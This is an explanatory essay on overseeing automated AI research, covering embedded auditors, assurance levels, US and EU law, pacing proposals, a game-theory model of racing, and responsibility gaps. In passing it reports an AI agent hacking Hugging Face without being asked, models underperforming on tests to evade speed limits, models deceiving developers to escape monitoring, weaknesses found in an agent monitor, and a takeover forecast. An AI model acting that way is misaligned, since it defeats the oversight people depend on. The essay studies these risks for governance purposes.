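An embedded auditor works inside a company for months with access to its staff, code and data. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR a more permanent place inside the company, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require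 them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's access and Anthropic's redactions have varied considerably between projects. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* left out nothing important to its conclusions, with a few exceptions that METR noted.

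| METR's work in 2026 | What it could examine | What the companies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Internal models and their reasoning | Little that mattered to the conclusions |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Nothing, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review |
| Assessment of acceleration, August to October | Internal data and interviews | Most of the most informative evidence |

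The heaviest redactions came when METR asked how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and why. The answer is closely tied to the company's most valuable secrets, but outsiders need it to judge whether human oversight can keep up. The embedded team will probably face the same conflict, even with much better access.

OpenAI has let outsiders test its safeguards directly. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, though METR has not verified this. METR also investigated an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face. Both projects were narrower than what an embedded team could do, but people who try to break a monitor can find weaknesses that a company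 doesn't know about and so can't report.

Both companies' auditors work by invitation. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Anthropic's description, AI companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That wording could cover both an evaluator who tests one finished model for a week and one who spends a year reading training code.

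### Levels of assurance, and who could provide them

Brundage and colleagues (2026) have proposed a scale that would show such differences. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, the scale runs from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors spend at least several months with deep access to a company's systems, security, safety processes and management. They also interview staff to learn how the processes work in practice. Even this scale does not include comprehension audits.

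By this standard, METR's October review was limited because it relied on a single document. The autumn assessment lasted long enough and included interviews, but it covered only the pace of research, and Anthropic could refuse requests. It is the most searching assessment the public has seen, but it would probably fall short of AAL-2 as an audit of the company.

Few people could carry out such audits. Anthropic wants evaluators to know how tests of frontier models can go wrong, to own no shares in the company they examine, and not to depend on it financially. People with that knowledge can usually earn more at an AI company. One member of METR's autumn team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

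Embedding six auditors at each of ten companies would take only sixty people, but few are qualified. Most would need years of experience with large training runs, which people now gain mainly at the companies they would be auditing. Some could audit companies they have not worked for, but they might hold shares in their former employer and would learn a competitor's secrets.

### Licensed private regulators

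In 2026, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who also co-wrote the comprehension audit proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to increase the supply of auditors. Governments would license private regulators to verify that AI companies comply with the law. Each government would set the outcomes companies must achieve, and each company would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better ways to check compliance, and the government would mainly supervise them.

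Private regulators could pay salaries that few governments can match and change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a company that chooses its own regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the banks' own products, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous.

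The government could revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but only if it noticed the leniency. That is hard if failures are rare and severe, because a lenient regulator and a strict one might have identical records until a severe failure occurs. The scheme would work better if the government assigned regulators to companies, or sent its own experts to repeat a random sample of the checks, though it would then need some of the scarce experts it had hoped to do without.

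### What the law requires for internal use

Much AI law starts to apply when a company offers a model to the public. But a model that helps build its successor can have a large effect before it is released, or even if it never is. The table lists what the main laws give outsiders.

| Law | In force from | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A public safety framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments |
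| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A public safety framework and faster incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | An annual independent audit, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Early notice of very large models, and safety reports on those a company puts on the market |

California's law deals with internal use most directly. Developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their public framework how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. The law also protects employees who work on safety and report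 serious dangers.

But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company whose staff no longer understand most of its training code has nothing to report unless it concludes that this could lead to such an event. If a model deceives its developer outside a test to escape monitoring, the developer must report it within 15 days, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law treats as large.

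New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline is an improvement on California's 15 days when research moves quickly. A company working at 1.9 times its earlier pace would make about four weeks' worth of progress, measured at the earlier pace, in 15 days and less than one week's worth in three.

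Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest on auditing. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. At Anthropic's current pace of development, a year is a long time between audits, so auditors would need to examine how a company is training its next model as well as the models it has finished.

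Under well-established guidance, US federal regulators expect banks to document their statistical models, log problems and fix them. Bodkin and colleagues note that the 2026 revision of that guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

### The European rules and Article 14

The EU AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes a set amount of computing power, or the company knows it will, so the Commission can learn of a large model before its release. Companies must also assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of such models and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger incentive than California's penalty.

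These duties mainly concern models that a company places on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point. One of its recitals, which guide its interpretation, also excludes cases where a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model which only writes training code fits this description. A regulator could reply that the code is essential to the successor, which the company will sell. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but it would help only after someone discovered what the internal model was doing.

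A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet these duties, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories assess the risk of losing control of a model and consider whether it could automate AI research. They also use independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is an official acknowledgement that qualified people are scarce. The company sends its safety report to the EU's AI Office when it puts the model on the market. By then, its own researchers may have been using the model for months.

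Article 14, the Act's best-known rule on human oversight, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. These requirements are close to what oversight of AI research needs, but they apply to systems used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and an agent that designs experiments for a successor model is not among them. Bodkin and colleagues add that the Act doesn't specify how much the people in charge must understand. A company could therefore comply with Article 14 even if nobody there could explain how its next model was trained.

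In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. A delay would make little difference to AI research, because Article 14 would not cover that research whenever the rules took effect.

### What companies could have to report

Existing laws tell governments a good deal about incidents and company policies but little about how far research has moved out of human hands. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, recommends filling this gap. GovAI is a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, and the paper's many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark of Anthropic. They want governments to supervise frontier companies through embedded auditors and to require regular reports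 on four matters:

- how much of its research and development a company has automated
- how fast its AI is progressing
- how it divides its research spending
- whether and how it uses AI in high-stakes research decisions

Anthropic already publishes figures on automation, and METR has estimated its pace. The third item is close to what METR planned to check before Anthropic withdrew that part of the work. Under a legal duty, the company could not have dropped the question midway. The fourth item may be the most useful for oversight. A company can automate most of its coding and still have people decide what to train, but little is publicly known about who or what shapes those decisions.

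Unless the government set common definitions, each company would choose its own for these reports, and Google's and Anthropic's indices already give very different pictures of progress. A company that wanted to avoid attention could also describe an AI's recommendation as mere "input" to a human decision. Embedded auditors could check such descriptions against what happened in particular cases, which is a good reason to require both reports and auditors.

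In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors can verify much yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She concludes that auditors should act like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy safety practices that work, outside researchers help set standards, and everyone tell careful auditors from lenient ones. If auditors published only their verdicts, a company could hire a lenient one and few people would notice.

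Although the science is immature, an auditor can already check whether a company reviewed the changes it promised to review, or whether its engineers can explain a grader. Measuring how likely a successor is to escape human control is much harder, and on that question published evidence is more useful than anyone's endorsement.

### Confidentiality and security

Anthropic's case for secrecy is stronger than the usual appeal to commercial interests. If the redacted evidence shows how to speed up research with AI, publishing it could help less careful developers do the same. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, made this argument on 4 December in a letter refusing to give the unredacted METR report to a committee of the British Parliament. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to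 assess.

The argument is stronger for hiding methods than for hiding results. The figure of 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's private report is now public, and competitors can't learn from it how to achieve the same acceleration, as they might from a detailed account of which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome. Some evidence could also come out later, once other developers have found the same methods.

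Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, pointed out in a reply the same day that a reason not to publish evidence does not rule out sharing it with officials in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

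Politicians on a committee could leak such a report and may lack the expertise to judge it. A government body with technical staff and secure offices, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could instead read it for them and say whether it supports METR's conclusions. California's law already partly follows this principle by keeping the risk summaries that companies send to the state out of public records.

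Outside auditors are also another target for people trying to steal sensitive information. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

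Auditors should probably not keep the most sensitive data on their own systems, because a small non-profit will find it hard to protect it as well as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can. The new arrangement at Anthropic reduces the need to, because METR's team works in the company's offices and on its equipment. But a company can usually see what people do on its own computers, so it could learn what an auditor was investigating before the auditor had finished. Employees who want to show an auditor something in confidence would need another way to do it.

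## Slowing development so that oversight can keep up

Pacing means that a company or government deliberately limits the speed of AI development so that existing checks can keep up. It reduces the demand for oversight, whereas auditors, checking tools and well-trained reviewers increase the capacity to meet it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls pacing "capability restraint" and lists it with safety progress and risk evaluation as one of three main factors in developing advanced AI safely.

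At the invented company whose agents make 8,000 changes a week, people read 1,000 of them and 146 serious defects escape. If the agents made only 2,000 changes and people still read 1,000, 26 would escape. But slowing development helps only if it slows the work that needs checking. A company could postpone its next model and still let agents rewrite its training code at full speed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this has changed. He wants to slow down now because AI plays a growing part in its own development and because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group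 of agents could take over the entire internet, though this forecast is his own judgement. He thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave safety researchers an extra year or two.

### What to limit

Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and have outside evaluators confirm that it is. This amounts to a series of capability checkpoints. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limits on computing power, on the use of new models in research, and on risk. GovAI recommends a limit on how fast capabilities grow. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes how developers could all pause once one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

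| Design | What it limits | Who would measure it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Moving on to more capable models | Evaluators inside the company | Persuade evaluators that weak safeguards are adequate |
| Computing minimums | Computing power for new capabilities | Auditors inside the company | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
| Nine-month lag | Use of new models in AI research | Auditors who see how staff use models | Describe AI research as ordinary programming |
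| Speed limit | Growth in measured capability | Evaluators who test internal models | Make models underperform on tests |
| Risk limit | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Several independent assessors | Put pressure on the assessors |
| Coordinated pause | All frontier training | The other participants, or inspectors | Train in secret |

Under the computing minimums, a company might have to use 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. If it had 100,000 chips, it could use only 5,000 to make its models more capable. It would also have to publish the results of its safety research and nearly all of the code. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide whether an experiment was about safety, which is often unclear, because a company that used its safety research chips to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor.

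The AI Futures Project would also ban companies from training on customers' data or buying data that outside AI systems generated. But people would keep finding more efficient methods, and a fixed percentage of a company's chips would amount to more chips as its stock grew. If the company tripled its chips in a year, its 5% would equal 15% of the original stock.

The lag would allow a model to do AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Testers and the public would have those months to find its faults before it could pass them on to a successor or sabotage the research. The rule also slows development most when feedback is fast. In Burtsev's example of a new generation every three months, making each model wait nine months before it helped with the next would raise the minimum time for an advantage to double from just under a year to 3.8 years. Auditors would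 have to make some difficult decisions about what counts as AI research, though. For example, an engineer might ask the newest model to write a general tool for moving files, and the training team might start using the tool a week later.

A speed limit would address people's concerns most directly, but it depends on measuring capability well. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable analyses. With such a wide range, a company could plausibly claim to be obeying a limit of 1.5 while a regulator claimed the opposite. Evaluators can also measure a jump in capability only after someone has trained the model. A company could train models to underperform, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on research tasks and having AI review the company's work.

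The risk limit is the project's preferred design, because it would reward a company for using safer methods and not merely for being slow. Its example starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project thinks regulation could reduce this to about 40%, or roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. The arithmetic works for 18 months, or 54 company-months:

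1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42

But if slowing down stretched the same transition to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the limit would have to fall as the slowdown lengthened. The project itself calls 1% a month enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Assessors would also have to estimate the risk with methods that nobody has validated, so this design depends most on institutions that barely exist. Computing minimums are cruder, but an auditor can check them by counting chips.

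### Anthropic's case for being able to pause

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that safety research and society could catch up. It expects it would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Such a pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it thinks this would mainly change which company was in front.

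By November the company's chief executive sounded less open to the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants a law that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want a way to stop in an emergency and hope never to use it. But they give some support to a claim by Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. He says Anthropic wants people to discuss an option it doesn't plan to take.

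Anthropic compares a pause with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. Inspectors could count the missiles and watch crews destroy them, and the destruction was irreversible. By contrast, a company that halts a training run keeps the partly trained model and can resume at any time. It also keeps the chips, and an inspector who sees them running can't tell from the outside whether they are answering customers' questions or training a successor. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic adds that such treaties took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long.

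Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, similarly argues in SiliconANGLE (2026) that private data centres and research on algorithms are far harder to track than nuclear facilities. Chips may be easier to track. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that a few American firms lead the market for AI chips and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. He lists this as an obstacle because a pause would need the supply chain's cooperation, but it also means inspectors could start from the sales records of a handful of firms.

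### Tools for checking a slowdown

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in summer 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Some already work within a single country, but those two rival states would need are mostly still proposals.

| Tool | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies, and protection for whistleblowers | What staff use the company's chips and models for | In use at Anthropic, by invitation |
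| Protected areas on chips that sign a record of what they ran | That particular chips ran an approved program | Needs further development for this purpose, and physical tampering could defeat it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a fact about a computation without revealing its contents | That a computation followed the rules, without exposing trade secrets | Needs further development for this purpose |
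| Network taps, which monitor traffic between chips | Whether chips are working together as they would in a large training run | Needs development to withstand a government that cheats |
| Refitting data centres so that they can run models but not train them | That a site cannot train a successor | A proposal |

The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors and ordinary law enforcement would be enough for a slowdown within the United States, and that the government could require one today with little preparation. An international agreement is harder because a government can tamper with equipment on its own territory or hide chips. Under the computing minimums described above, a country that hid just 5% of its chips could do twice as much research as the rules allowed.

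Network taps may also become less useful as training changes. In much of modern training, a model attempts problems and a grader scores the attempts, which look much like ordinary work for customers.

The project warns that if countries wanted to pause before the tools were ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips. This is a strong reason to build the tools early, even for people who doubt that a pause will ever be necessary. GovAI recommends building them early, as does Brakel (2026) in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

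### When two rivals start and when they hold back

Verification matters because each side may want to continue development regardless of what the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position that way. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) tests this description with a simple game and finds it correct only for some levels of risk.

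Two players, A and B, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1 but causes an expected damage of *r* to both players. If both start and the risks add up, each suffers an expected damage of 2*r*. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A holds back | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

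If B starts, A gets 1 − 2*r* by starting and −*r* by holding back, so A does better by starting when *r* is below 1. If B holds back, A gets 1 − *r* by starting and 0 by holding back, so A again does better by starting when *r* is below 1. Both players therefore start whenever *r* is below 1, but when *r* is between ½ and 1, each would be better off if neither did.

When *r* is ¼, both players start and each gains ½. When *r* is ¾, both still start, but each loses ½. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. When *r* is 3/2, both hold back, because even a player who started alone would lose ½.

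Conitzer then considers the opposite assumption, that a second attempt adds no risk. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends in disaster, or never does, and nobody knows which. If both start, each then gets 1 − *r*. With *r* at 3/2:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −½, −½ | −½, −3/2 |
| A holds back | −3/2, −½ | 0, 0 |

Now A's best choice depends on B's. If B holds back, A should too, and gets 0 instead of −½. If B starts, A can't avoid the danger, so it does better to start too and take the benefit, getting −½ instead of −3/2. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

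Conitzer imagines two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one of them always lights candles, the other gains no safety by not lighting any. They could have started doing this when only tiny, harmless candles were available, and continued when the shop began to sell much bigger ones. Conitzer suspects that AI developers have similarly continued a race that began when the systems were weak.

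He thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. To extend his game to that case, let *s* be the share of the second player's risk that adds to the first's, so that each player gets 1 − (1 + *s*)*r* if both start. If one player has started, the other should start too when *r* is below 1/*s*. The table shows the results.

| Outcome | Risks don't add (*s* = 0) | Half adds (*s* = ½) | Risks add fully (*s* = 1) |
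|---|---|---|---|
| Both start, and both gain | *r* below 1 | *r* below ⅔ | *r* below ½ |
| Both start, and both lose | Never | *r* from ⅔ to 1 | *r* from ½ to 1 |
| Each does what it expects the other to do | *r* above 1 | *r* from 1 to 2 | Never |
| Both hold back | Never | *r* above 2 | *r* above 1 |

In the second row, a player wants to cheat even when sure that the other is holding back, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. In the third, a player who is sure of the other has no reason to cheat, so good evidence that the other has stopped may be enough. Anthropic's June paper says the company expects to pause if others verifiably do, which fits the third row, but it also describes an enormous incentive to continue in secret, which fits the second.

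In the game, both players face the same risk and know how large it is. In reality, a company that believes *r* is ¼ will start even if the true figure is 3/2, and a more careful rival may then decide that it has nothing to lose by following. Conitzer mainly concludes that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to estimate *r*. He reports that when he and others at an October workshop tried to list the conditions for going ahead safely, their suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to preventing the AI from sending out space probes. He thinks they were imagining quite different outcomes.

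There is also no single point at which people decide whether to allow recursive self-improvement. Conitzer notes that people could create one by defining a red line, but they would first have to choose a definition of recursive self-improvement. A ban on any use of AI to improve models would outlaw what every leading company does today, while a ban on only fully autonomous self-improvement might not apply until people had already lost track of the research.

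### What governments and campaigners have asked for

Britain has proposed the most prominent international agreement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

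- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands

None of these limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The first could require a slowdown if people could no longer follow the work well enough to step in, but the government has not said that it would. Its advisers gave it grounds to go further. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *Britain prioritises international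 agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated British law.

Other leaders had already called for controls in September, in a statement the Finnish president's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Most of the companies such a body would need to inspect are in the United States and China, and neither country has to accept it.

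The US government has so far preferred voluntary and limited measures. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with the accord on outside auditors. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't slow development. The government can also act quickly. According to Goldstein, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

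It is harder to tell what China would accept. Goldstein believes Beijing is unlikely to join a pause and has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt America's lead. He also criticises Anthropic for never mentioning China in its June paper. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before it called for a slowdown. The views of an American analyst and a Chinese university do not establish what the Chinese government would do if Washington made it a serious offer.

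On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, the campaign groups AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and the French centre CeSIA issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026). They urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already asked companies to do the same. The groups object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they ask governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify.

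The statement also calls for an independent authority that can enforce safety requirements, including for models that companies use only internally. Under its proposals, auditors would choose what to examine and be free to publish what they find, and governments would be ready to respond to a crisis together, with a way of shutting systems down. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed it. The demand for a common threshold addresses a real weakness, since without one the same acceleration would require action at one company and not at another. But the statement doesn't specify where the threshold should be, which is the hardest thing to negotiate.

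### Rivals, incumbents and delayed cures

The most common objection is that the least careful developers would catch up, which is also Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. A slowdown could then make things less safe, because the first very powerful system would come from whoever cared least about safety.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might just give China better models to steal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions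 and has other ways to restrain China.

These replies justify a short American slowdown but not a long one. By the project's own estimate, the United States could gain at most a year or so acting alone, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades. A long agreement would also be dangerous because chips would pile up while it lasted, and if it collapsed, companies could use them all at once and advance faster than if they had never slowed down.

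Others object that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?* for the think tank Chatham House, says people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not accept it as cover for entrenching American companies. The rules could well entrench the leading companies. If every company may use 5% of its computing power to develop new capabilities, one with a million chips gets 50,000 for this research and one with 100,000 gets 5,000.

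A company's proposal can be right whatever its motives, but those motives are a good reason not to let it write the rules. Governments could set the limits and independent auditors could check that companies comply, as the civil society statement proposes. Governments could also restrict only the most capable models, which would let smaller companies catch up. But this would strengthen the first objection, because some of those companies may be less careful. No design fully answers both objections, so a government has to decide whether it is more worried about one company becoming dominant or about less careful companies catching up.

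Delay also harms the people AI could help. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, slowing development by even one year would make them come too late for many patients.

Pacing wouldn't take away the models that doctors and scientists already have. Under the computing minimums, companies would have to use most of their chips to serve customers, so existing models could become cheaper and easier to get. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and slower AI development wouldn't delay that kind of research by much. Some patients would still lose a treatment that a more capable model would have found in time. In Conitzer's game, their loss is part of the benefit that a player gives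 up by holding back. Whether that benefit outweighs the danger depends on *r*, which nobody has been able to measure.

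## Why the loss of human understanding matters morally

Delaying a cure is easier to justify if people gain something important in return. The practical benefit of understanding AI research is that people can catch mistakes, but automated checks may one day catch nearly all of them. Four arguments, about responsibility, legitimacy, freedom and the value of understanding itself, imply that something would still be wrong if nobody understood how the most powerful models were built.

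In a hypothetical case, a government buys a new model to decide claims for disability benefits. An AI agent wrote a grader used to train the model. The grader rewarded confident answers even when they were wrong, and nobody at the model's developer understood it well enough to notice. The model now rejects thousands of valid claims.

### Who can answer for the harm

A common view about blame leads to the first argument:

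1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. If nobody understood how a model came to behave as it does, nobody had that control.
3. So nobody is responsible for the harm the model causes.
4. It is wrong to expose people to serious harm for which nobody can fairly answer.
5. So it is wrong to develop and use such models.

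The classic defence of the first three steps is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally the manufacturer is responsible if a machine is faulty and the operator is responsible for how they use it, because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings, and a machine that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some errors. Matthias also described programmers who use software to evolve other software, and wrote that such a programmer "creates a machine that programs itself".

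Matthias did not draw the conclusion in step 5. He thought people could not realistically give up such machines and would have to find new ways of assigning responsibility. He also pointed out that society already accepts some losses that are nobody's fault, such as a remote-controlled vehicle falling into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, and shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Anyone who defends step 4 therefore has to explain how a rejected claimant differs from the victim of a storm. The best answer is probably that a company chose to build the model and makes money from it.

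That choice also casts doubt on step 2. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible for drinking before driving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses this example to explain how responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. Similarly, executives who knowingly release a model that nobody understands can be held responsible for taking that risk, even if they could not have predicted that the model would reject valid claims. The gap is therefore narrower than the argument implies. It is widest when everyone involved reasonably believed that somebody else understood the work.

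Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The grader in the benefits case has the same fault, since it responds to confidence instead of correctness.

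The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must both understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which no one meets both requirements. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. Engineers might know that a grader is unreliable but assume that the people who approve releases will allow for it, while those people think the grader works.

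Meeting the two conditions does not make a system good. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon in an unlawful attack has control over the weapon, and a government that wanted its model to reject valid claims would have control over the model.

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, but in practice people often find someone to blame, and it may be the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology's reputation.

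One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because the reading they relied on wrongly suggested that there was plenty of water. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they had much less control than the public assumed. She sees the same danger for the safety driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

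Her cases are a few famous accidents, so they don't show how often this happens. But an AI company that asks one engineer to approve thousands of changes creates the conditions for it. If the benefits model fails, investigators will find that engineer's name in the approval records.

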